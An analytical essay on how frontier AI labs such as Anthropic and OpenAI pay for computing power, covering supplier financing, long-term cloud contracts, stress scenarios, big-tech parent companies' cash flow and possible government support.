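Scarce chips may be a stronger reply than any of these. If everyone wants AGI and there is not enough computing power to run it, its price will stay high even if every lab's model is the same. Most of the profit would go to whoever controls the chips. A lab that had signed long-term contracts for computing power at today's prices would share in it, so Anthropic's commitments are partly a bet that computing power will become more valuable.

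The competition argument weakens the claim that investors can count on superintelligence to repay them. They may still keep investing, because they doubt the argument or hope to sell their stakes before it proves right. The argument also makes broad adoption more important to investors who expect an ordinary return. At a 5% profit margin, a lab would need $2.9 trillion in annual sales to justify a $1.4 trillion valuation.

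### If valuations fell

If its share price fell, Anthropic would still have its $249 billion, and shareholders could not force it to cut research because the founders control half the votes. The lower price would affect it when it next needed to raise money.

A company worth $1.49 trillion would have to sell about 7% of itself to raise $100 billion. If its valuation halved, it would have to sell 13%, and if it fell by four-fifths, about a third. Existing owners would dislike giving up that much, but a lab that believed it was close to automating its research might accept it. A lower valuation would also make the lab's shares less attractive to staff, so it would have to pay them more in cash.

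OpenAI is more exposed because, by its latest forecast, it will burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The two years' burn equals about 7% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and about 14% at half that valuation. Even at the lower valuation, OpenAI could fund its plans by selling shares if investors would buy them. The greater danger is that it and investors couldn't agree on a price. OpenAI turned down a listing below $1 trillion in June, when it could afford to wait, but it would have less choice if it were running out of cash.

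The effect on research would depend on why valuations had fallen. If investors became nervous but customers kept buying, a lab could move chips from experiments to serving customers, earning more but doing less research. If customers left as well, the lab could give its researchers the spare chips, which it would still have to pay for. Research might then speed up until the lab could no longer pay its suppliers. A collapse in demand could therefore take a year or more to slow research at a lab with Anthropic's savings.

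Labs without products have no customers to serve with their chips, and their next round of funding depends entirely on what investors believe at the time.

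## Financing by cloud providers and chipmakers

Cloud providers and chipmakers have an extra reason to fund a lab, because it will spend much of the money on their products. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI. Their money lets a lab buy compute before it has the sales to pay for it. In return, the lab usually signs contracts that it can't honour for long without customers.

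### How suppliers fund a lab

The simplest way for cloud providers and chipmakers to finance an AI lab is to buy its shares. In 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares and Amazon bought about $5 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, as part of a deal in which Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

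Suppliers have also promised future funding, with conditions. Until December 2030, Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more, but Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Weak sales could therefore delay some of the money just when Anthropic needed it. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each dependent on a computing capacity milestone. Amazon's funding doesn't depend on sales, but it comes with more capacity that Anthropic has to pay for.

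Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. About $6.2 billion has not converted, because the extra shares would take Amazon past a 12% cap on its ownership. These notes carry no interest. When they fall due, Amazon can recover the loan by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

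Broadcom's arrangement is purely supplier credit. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, but it can never draw the money as cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9% a year, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. The rate is 13% on notes that Anthropic issues while it is in breach of the agreement.

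Other companies also build data centres before Anthropic pays for them. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares this to a shop that signs a 20-year lease before the shopping centre exists. The developer shows the lease to a bank to borrow the construction money, and the bank relies on the tenant even though the developer owes the debt.

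### One dollar round the loop

Critics call these deals circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue. Suppose Amazon buys $1 of new Anthropic shares and supplying $1 of computing costs it 60 cents (an invented figure).

1. Amazon hands over $1 and records an investment worth $1, which is not an expense.
2. Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's chips.
3. Amazon reports $1 of revenue and 40 cents of profit.
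4. If new investors later pay a higher price for Anthropic's shares, Amazon also reports a gain on its stake.

In effect, Amazon has swapped computing that cost it 60 cents to provide for Anthropic shares that it bought for $1. The computing is real, and so is any research that Anthropic does with it. Amazon's 40 cents of profit depends on the value of the shares, and Amazon loses money if they turn out to be worth less than 60 cents. The dollar of revenue also isn't evidence that anyone other than these two companies wants to buy AI. It would be evidence of that only if Anthropic had paid the bill with money from its customers.

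The gains in the last step can be very large. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 without receiving that sum in cash (Fortune, 2026). At the end of September it valued its stake at $238.7 billion, including $146.2 billion for the notes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic valued the same notes on the same day at $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion difference shows how much such gains depend on estimates. The rise in the notes' value accounts for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's net loss.

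### The main contracts

Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud providers require it to pay a minimum "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, called a true-up. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the amounts from the amended filing of 2 November, and the SpaceX terms come from Zinner.

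| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
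| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX were worth $1.25 billion a month in May, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. They have since grown, and the bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, or $37 billion a year. Either company could end both contracts by about the middle of 2027, so Anthropic could avoid paying for unused chips but could also lose chips that it needs.

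OpenAI's contracts are larger but less transparent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) puts them at $730.4 billion, including $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and Cerebras. The remaining $138 billion matches the amount the same ledger implies for Amazon. OpenAI has published no prospectus, and its suppliers' documents don't show whether it could cancel $688 billion of the total.

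*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) gave a much higher figure in June, about $1.2 trillion, by including the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. It doesn't give an amount for each supplier and warns that the figures overlap. For example, a chip that OpenAI has arranged to get from Nvidia might sit in an Oracle data centre and be counted twice.

Microsoft earns money from OpenAI as a supplier and a shareholder, and it also takes 20% of OpenAI's revenue, up to a total of $38 billion by 2030.

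### Do the labs prop up the clouds?

If the labs bought computing mainly with their suppliers' money, part of the cloud providers' reported growth would be their own investment returning as revenue. The labs certainly dominate future orders. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts in AIStockWire's ledger. Their commitments to Amazon total $248 billion, equal to about 43% of the $578 billion of cloud orders Amazon had yet to fulfil in September. All of Oracle's $300 billion in the ledger comes from OpenAI.

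In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was high enough to buy its computing without investment from Google and Amazon. Its compute and infrastructure cost about $18.8 billion, roughly $14 billion less than its revenue of $33.2 billion. The $15 billion that Google and Amazon paid for shares would have covered most of that cost, but not all of it. Some of the revenue came from the cloud providers, so it isn't entirely independent of Anthropic's suppliers.

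A common figure for Anthropic's spending on research compute is probably too high. Kahn puts it at $9.7 billion, but Global Data Center Hub puts the company's entire compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion. Kahn's figure probably includes other research costs, such as pay. If so, Anthropic's savings would last longer than estimates based on it suggest.

OpenAI fits the critics' description better, because its expected revenue for 2026 would not even cover its compute bill. In 2025, about half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, and 9% of its revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank.

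Cloud providers' current revenue depends less on the labs than their future orders do. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue and 4.1% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. If the labs failed, these companies would mainly lose the growth that their shareholders expect.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in its first public filing, so journalists added up the contracts. Some of the filing's figures overlap, and each count included different commitments. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (The Information) covered only those 11 months. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) included an estimate for later deliveries of Google's chips, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. Anthropic then published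 its own total, as *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports. It updated that total eight days later, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud contracts, including $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft | Kahn |
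| $517 billion | Deals signed in 11 months | The Information |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion estimated for chips arriving in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment | Tully |
| $671.5 billion | Signed compute contracts at their maximum value, without data-centre leases | AIStockWire |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus chip leases | Kahn |
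| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure on 10 November | EconoTimes |

The largest figure is the best guide to what Anthropic plans to pay, but it overstates what Anthropic is obliged to pay. About half of it, $451.2 billion, is for leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

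Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The payments average about $117 billion a year between those dates, then about $30 billion a year to 2045.

### Fixed bills and uncertain sales

Anthropic has to order most of its computing power 12 to 18 months in advance, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. It could avoid this mismatch by renting chips only when it needs them, but that is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long contracts.

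Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company will lose customers to competitors if it orders too little computing capacity and may not earn enough to pay for it if it orders too much. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. The company is also trying to match its sales more closely to its bills by offering businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

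Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, to just under $17 billion. In a simple stress case, that growth halves, and the company pays the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 but buys no other compute. Its other costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding $2 billion for matching charitable donations. At that level, they would add $23 billion over the year, bringing total costs to about $94 billion.

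| Change in revenue each quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 47% | $195 billion | +$101 billion |
| Grows 23.5% (growth halves) | $118 billion | +$24 billion |
| Grows 12% | $91 billion | −$3 billion |
| No growth | $68 billion | −$26 billion |
| Falls 12% | $50 billion | −$44 billion |

Anthropic could pay its bills comfortably if growth halved. October's sales suggest growth had already slowed to about that rate, so this isn't a harsh test. But with the $249 billion it has from savings and its share sale, Anthropic would also survive the first year in all the other rows.

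In the following years, until the end of 2030, fixed payments average $117 billion a year and other costs add $23 billion. To cover both from sales, Anthropic would need about $140 billion a year, roughly twice the third quarter's rate. If sales stopped growing, it would lose about $72 billion a year and run out of money around the end of 2030, about $11 billion short. After that, flat sales would be enough, because fixed payments drop to about $30 billion a year. If sales instead fell 12% a quarter for a year and then levelled off, the money would last until about the autumn of 2029, and sales would not cover even the smaller payments after 2030.

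These dates are rough because the calculation spreads the later payments evenly and ignores taxes and interest. Price cuts would make the dates earlier. Leaving the SpaceX contracts could make them later, since it would save up to $37 billion a year for the rest of the contracts' terms.

The stress case supports part of each side's argument. Anthropic can keep adding compute for three or four years after its sales stop growing, which is long enough for research to move well ahead of the market. During that time, it could give researchers the growing number of chips that customers weren't using. But it needs its existing customers to keep paying, because if sales fell and stayed down, it could not honour the same contracts without new money from investors or suppliers.

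OpenAI has less room. In June, Rolfes put its committed compute payments at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure exceeded the $62 billion of revenue then projected for that year. If OpenAI's latest forecast is right, its 2027 revenue will be $105 billion, more than the 2028 payment in that estimate. It has also signed more contracts since.

### Who would absorb the loss

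If Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, its shareholders would probably lose money first, and Amazon is one of the largest. Amazon's stake is worth more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, so Amazon has more to lose as an owner than as a supplier.

Smaller suppliers depend much more on the payments themselves. Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue and 63% of SpaceX's. For Nscale, a data-centre company, it is about 23 times current revenue. Broadcom has also guaranteed most of the debt of the company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, so it could lose its rent and also owe money to that company's lenders.

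Landlords and power companies are exposed for the longest. Some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five. A chip owner can take back the chips and lease them to someone else, but the owner of a gas plant built for one data centre may have no other buyer nearby.

### Would a partner keep the research running?

A supplier that owns part of a lab has good reason to help it through a bad year, and helping may cost little. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $0.9 billion a year to operate, against rent of $12–15 billion. If no other tenant wanted the chips, the owner could accept shares instead of rent and spend little cash to keep the lab's experiments going. An owner with large debts would find this harder because it needs the rent to pay its lenders.

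If Anthropic fell behind its rivals while demand for AI stayed strong, other customers would want the chips, and each month of free rent would cost the supplier a month's rent from one of them. SpaceX could end its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI too, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A partner is therefore more likely to rescue a lab during an industry-wide slump than to rescue one that has fallen behind its competitors.

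Microsoft has already eased OpenAI's terms once. In April 2026, the companies agreed to cap OpenAI's revenue-share payments at $38 billion, which Rolfes estimates will save OpenAI $70–97 billion by 2030. OpenAI gave up its share of the sales that Microsoft hosts in return, so both sides made concessions. Still, the deal shows that a partner may prefer to renegotiate with a loss-making lab rather than hold it to the original contract.

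Keeping old chips running is much cheaper than buying new ones. Another gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion up front, and a supplier would struggle to justify that for a lab that couldn't pay for the capacity it already had. Partners could plausibly sustain a lab's research at its existing scale through a slump, but the lab would probably need paying customers again before they built it more capacity.

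## Research paid for by advertising and cloud profits

A lab inside a profitable company doesn't have to find a partner willing to wait for payment. Google and Meta can fund frontier research with advertising revenue, and Microsoft can fund its own models with income from office software and cloud services. These labs could go years without selling a model, as long as their parent companies keep earning enough and choose to spend it on research.

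### What the parent companies earn and spend

The table covers July to September 2026. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's businesses bring in. Free cash flow is what remains after the company pays for data centres, chips and other equipment. The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent, come from Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, and Meta's from Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Microsoft's operating profit comes from its *FY27 Q1* and its cash flow from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

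| $ billion | Operating profit | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | Capital spending of about 300, up from 200 in 2026 |
| Meta | 13.0 (22.9 before a legal settlement) | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | No figure with these results; 135–145 in 2026 |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 18.6 | Higher capital spending and positive free cash flow in the year to June 2027 |

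For Alphabet and Meta, operating cash flow is the sum of capital spending and free cash flow. Microsoft's figures don't add up exactly, mainly because it acquires some of its capacity through finance leases, which it pays off over several years. The $300 billion figure is provisional because Alphabet's finance chief has promised more detail on spending with the next results.

Only Microsoft's capital spending has grown at about the same rate as its operating cash flow. Its operating cash flow rose 29% in a year, and 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports a 30% rise in its capital spending. Meta's capital spending rose 80% while its operating cash flow rose about 9%. Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled, from $24 billion, while its operating profit rose 30%. These capital spending totals all include equipment for cloud customers, advertising and other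 products, so they are far larger than the cost of the labs.

### Google

Google can spread AI without persuading anyone to buy it, because it can add AI to a search engine that people already use and advertisers pay for. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users.

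Google's search revenue growth slowed even though searches increased, from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected. Clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Advertisers paid 4% more per click, which accounts for the rest of the 12%.

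Some investors fear "AI cannibalizing the franchise", as the portfolio manager David Wagner put it, because people satisfied by an AI answer have less reason to click on an ad. That could explain why clicks grew more slowly while searches increased, but so could weaker demand from advertisers. If the fear is justified, Google's research could reduce the profits that pay for it.

Google also rents out its chips. Its cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the quarter, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. That increase, which came from businesses that want computing power, many of them for AI, equals about four-fifths of the growth in Alphabet's total operating profit. Most of the company's profit still comes from outside the cloud. Google can keep its lab at its present size with advertising money, but it increasingly relies on selling AI infrastructure to expand the lab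 as fast as its rivals are growing.

### Meta

Meta comes closest to paying for frontier research without AI customers. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which Gerut describes as Meta's first frontier model. Meta's capital spending over the previous two quarters was nearly $66 billion. Much of the equipment it bought serves its apps, but the company paid to build a leading model before it had revenue from one.

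Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* points to another advantage for Meta. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give up cloud sales whenever they keep chips for themselves, while Meta has no cloud business competing with its consumer products for chips. The advantage is smaller than it seems, because Meta could look for an outside tenant. SpaceX, which also lacks a large cloud business, found one for an entire data centre.

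Building too many data centres would be a more expensive mistake for Meta than for Google, because Meta has no cloud business. Google can offer its spare capacity to thousands of existing customers. Meta's data centres mainly support its own applications, as Carpinelli and colleagues note, so it would have to build a rental business or find a few very large tenants.

Meta can profit from its models without selling them. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reports that its Muse models lowered the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, which companies run before trying a system on live users. Advertising revenue rose 26% in the same quarter, though Meta has not shown how much of that growth came from AI. A model that made ads more effective could pay for itself even if Meta never released it.

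### Microsoft's scarce chips

Microsoft has more demand for chips than it can meet. In a January 2026 call with analysts, whose transcript Microsoft (2026) published, finance chief Amy Hood explained how the company divides them:

1. Microsoft's own AI products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, come first.
2. Research and product development come next.
3. Customers of Azure, its cloud service, get "the remainder".

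Azure's revenue grew 39% that quarter. Hood said the figure would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Each percentage point of growth was worth roughly $0.2 billion a quarter, judging by Azure's full-year revenue. Microsoft therefore gave up at least that much in cloud sales, and possibly far more, since Hood gave no upper limit.

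Chief executive Satya Nadella had defended the same choice a few months earlier. Microsoft was turning away some cloud business because "we have to fund our own R&D and model capability", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. On Hood's account, Microsoft puts its researchers ahead of paying cloud customers, which it would be unlikely to do if research had to wait for sales.

Microsoft makes enough profit to fund a frontier lab of its own, but for now it is paying for one that follows close behind the leaders. According to AlphaSense, it wants its own models, called MAI, to come close to the best ones three to six months after those appear, and to cost far less to train. In the meantime, it can offer its customers models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

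The order of priority can also change. Microsoft's service for building AI applications more than tripled its revenue in the year to September, partly because the company gave customers more capacity. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Microsoft has strained to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, is much smaller than the other three companies and has less money to give its lab. Anthropic, a rival, rents data centres from SpaceX, which can use the growing rent to support its own research. This cross-subsidy depends on Anthropic's customers. If Anthropic left, SpaceX's researchers could use the empty data centres, but SpaceX would have to run them without the rent.

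### How long the subsidy could last

Anthropic's compute bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter gives an idea of what it costs to run a leading lab. At $40 billion a year, that would take about 25% of Alphabet's operating profit, slightly less of Microsoft's, and 44% of Meta's before its legal settlement. All three could pay it as long as their main businesses held up.

A growing bill is much harder to pay. The table shows when it would equal the company's entire operating profit if that profit stayed at its latest level.

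| Company | Yearly operating profit | If the bill doubles each year | If the bill quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $162 billion | 24 months | 12 months |
| Meta | $92 billion | 14 months | 7 months |
| Microsoft | $184 billion | 26 months | 13 months |

The companies could last somewhat longer than this, because the profits are what remains after paying for their existing research. Profits could also grow. If Alphabet's profits kept rising 30% a year, a bill that doubled annually would take 39 months to catch up with them. But even the largest corporate profits could cover exponentially growing costs for only a few years.

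Alphabet already needs outside money. At the third quarter's rate, its businesses bring in about $169 billion of cash a year, $131 billion less than its expected capital spending in 2027. If cash flow grew 25%, as fast as revenue, the gap would still be about $89 billion. To fund its 2027 capital spending entirely from cash flow at the current rate, Alphabet would have to spend less than it plans to in 2026.

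So far investors have covered the difference. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Together these sales raised more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall. If Alphabet borrowed the full $131 billion at an assumed 5% interest rate, the yearly interest would be about 4% of its operating profit. It could do that for several years if its other businesses stayed healthy. It has less freedom to change course, because it has made $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, which equal more than six years of cash flow at the current rate.

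Meta plans to spend only slightly more in 2026 than its cash flow of about $131 billion a year. That gap could widen quickly, because forecasters expect capital spending across the industry to rise by about half in 2027. The same increase at Meta would bring its spending to roughly $213 billion. Meta must also cover legal costs from the same cash. It expects to pay American states about $18 billion over a decade to settle claims about young users' safety, and it plans to appeal a separate $25 billion privacy penalty.

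Microsoft has the most room to spend more before it has to borrow. It could first suspend its dividends and share purchases, which returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter. However, its profits don't yet reflect the full cost of its chips, because accounting rules let it spread the cost of servers over six years. About $34 billion of the quarter's spending went to short-lived assets, mainly chips, which will reduce operating profit by about $1.4 billion in each of the next 24 quarters. If Microsoft bought that much every quarter, the combined charge would eventually reach $34 billion a quarter, compared with its current operating profit of $46 billion. That profit already reflects part of the charge, from past purchases, but the increase will put pressure on profits unless the new chips bring in revenue.

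### How shareholders reacted

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in the hours after its October results, erasing over $280 billion of market value, though the company had not raised its spending forecast for the year. Wagner blamed weak growth outside the cloud business. Another analyst, Luke Lango, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Wagner was concerned about the profits that subsidize AI, and Lango about what happens when they run short.

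Meta's shares first rose more than 5% on strong revenue, but by the next morning they had fallen 3%. Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, attributes the fall to the company's spending forecast. Meta had raised only the low end of that forecast, from $130 billion to $135 billion, so investors were probably reacting as much to negative free cash flow as to the new forecast.

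Microsoft's shares fell after its January results even though adjusted earnings per share had grown 24%. An analyst on the call said investors were worried that capital spending was growing faster than expected and Azure more slowly. In October the shares rose about 2.5% after Azure's growth sped up and capital spending came in below forecasts. Investors may have read too much into the lower spending, which Hood said partly reflected late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft had also made an accounting change in July that moves some future data-centre leases out of the capital spending total.

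None of the three companies cut its plans in response. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of Meta's votes through shares with extra voting rights, so other shareholders can't replace the board or order it to spend less. Alphabet's founders also hold shares with extra votes. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its managers have more to fear from unhappy shareholders.

Voting control protects research best when the company doesn't need new money. Meta can almost fund its own spending, so Zuckerberg could ignore a lower share price for some time. Alphabet will probably need tens of billions of dollars from outside in 2027, and its founders can't make anyone buy its shares or bonds. Meta is creating a new class of stock to help fund its AI work. If the new shares carry few votes, Meta could raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, but it would still need buyers.

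A lab that depends on one founder's support can survive years of losses and still lose its budget when the founder turns to another project. Zuckerberg kept Meta's virtual-reality business going while it lost money, but Meta is now moving some of that business's funding to AI.

### Whether the spending depends on AI sales

Meta could afford frontier research before it sold AI, which disproves the claim that a company must sell AI first. The weaker claim, that money for research keeps coming only while someone expects AI to earn it back, has more support. Pichai points to searches and cloud customers. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's "investments are paying off" and that its core business was strong. In a July call, Hood linked the next year's capital spending to "demand signals" across Microsoft's products (Microsoft, 2026).

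Executives have good reason to tell shareholders that research will increase sales, whatever their private motives, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. Hood's answer to a question about building too many data centres is more informative because it describes what Microsoft would do. She said that most of the money goes to chips, which the company can order at fairly short notice, and that "if the demand environment changes, you just slow down". Short-lived equipment has grown from half of Microsoft's capital spending to about three-quarters in a year, which makes slowing down easier. Nadella compared the AI boom to the period before 1873, when a railway boom ended in a financial panic, and said he expected "ups and downs".

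Microsoft would probably not have to slow down if one or two labs failed, because nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies. A broad fall in demand for cloud services would test its willingness to pay for research much more, and none of the three companies has faced one during the AI boom.

OpenAI and Anthropic need people or businesses to pay for AI. Because Google and Meta sell advertising, they can profit when people use AI for free, or when AI improves an advertising system that users never see. Their research can continue without AI sales, but Google in particular has a strong reason to spread its models widely, because it earns more when people keep using its search engine.

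An in-house lab is also less sure of keeping its chips than a lab that rents them. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon reserve capacity for years, and neither supplier can simply reassign it. Researchers at Google, Meta or Microsoft have no such contract with their employer. If cloud customers offered more for the chips, or advertising profits fell, the parent company could cut the lab's share in its next budget.

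## Government money as a substitute for customers

A government can tax and borrow, so it can pay for research that never earns a profit. The US government could easily afford one frontier lab's current computing bill, but it is much less clear that the government would choose to pay or could act as fast as the labs expand.

### Forms of public support

Some forms of public money remove a lab's need for customers, while others only postpone it.

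| Form | What the government does | Does the lab still need customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buys AI models or services | Yes, but the government is one of them |
| Grant or tax credit | Gives money or reduces a tax bill | Not for the part it covers |
| Loan | Lends money, often at a low rate | Yes, to repay it |
| Guarantee | Promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't | Yes, unless the government ends up paying |
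| Equity stake | Buys shares | Not at once, though the state may want a return |
| Public compute | Builds data centres and decides who uses them | No, while the state keeps paying |
| National project | Runs the research or hires companies to do it | No, while the state keeps paying |

Some recent US government support has gone to electricity. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department approved a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas, where data centres are increasing demand for power. The loan equals about one month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which is about $40 billion a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The loan must be repaid, and it funds power lines rather than chips.

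A larger example is a planned 10-gigawatt data centre that a SoftBank subsidiary is developing in southern Ohio. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that the US government controls the site's power supply and that Japan is paying for it under a trade deal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all discussed the site with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was helping to decide who would get the power. Ten gigawatts is about five times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The government could therefore strongly influence which lab expands, but that lab would still need money for chips and rent.

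Other governments support AI in different ways. Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest their states' savings, have bought shares in American labs. The European Union plans large computing centres called AI gigafactories. China gives large subsidies to industries it considers strategic, including chips and AI, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission, which Congress created to study the security risks of trade with China, thinks Beijing wants to become self-sufficient and earn more from exports. China could justify funding research without customers for the sake of self-sufficiency, but it would need buyers for the results to increase its export earnings.

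### The dispute over guarantees for OpenAI

A federal loan guarantee can attract a lot of private lending at no initial cost to the government. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer borrows $100 billion for a data centre at 9% interest. A guarantee that cut the rate to 5% would save the developer $4 billion a year. If the developer had a one-in-five chance of defaulting, and half the loan could be recovered after a default, the government's expected loss would be $10 billion. A lab with weak credit would therefore want a guarantee, but taxpayers might object.

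In early November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a government "backstop" could help attract investment in AI infrastructure. Nobody knows how long AI data centres will stay useful, which makes lending against them risky. Friar said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

After widespread criticism, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want government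 guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). The next day, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider the idea (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

OpenAI had already asked the White House for other kinds of help in March and October 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The company wanted the government to extend a Chips Act tax credit to AI data centres. It also suggested providing loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Warren thought these could "prop up" OpenAI's commercial data centres. If she is right, the October request is hard to reconcile with Altman's denial. Warren asked the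 White House to disclose any plans to support AI companies by 1 December.

Sacks's reasoning applies when one lab fails and its rivals are healthy. It is little help in predicting what the government would do if investors abandoned all the labs at once, which is when frontier research would most need public money.

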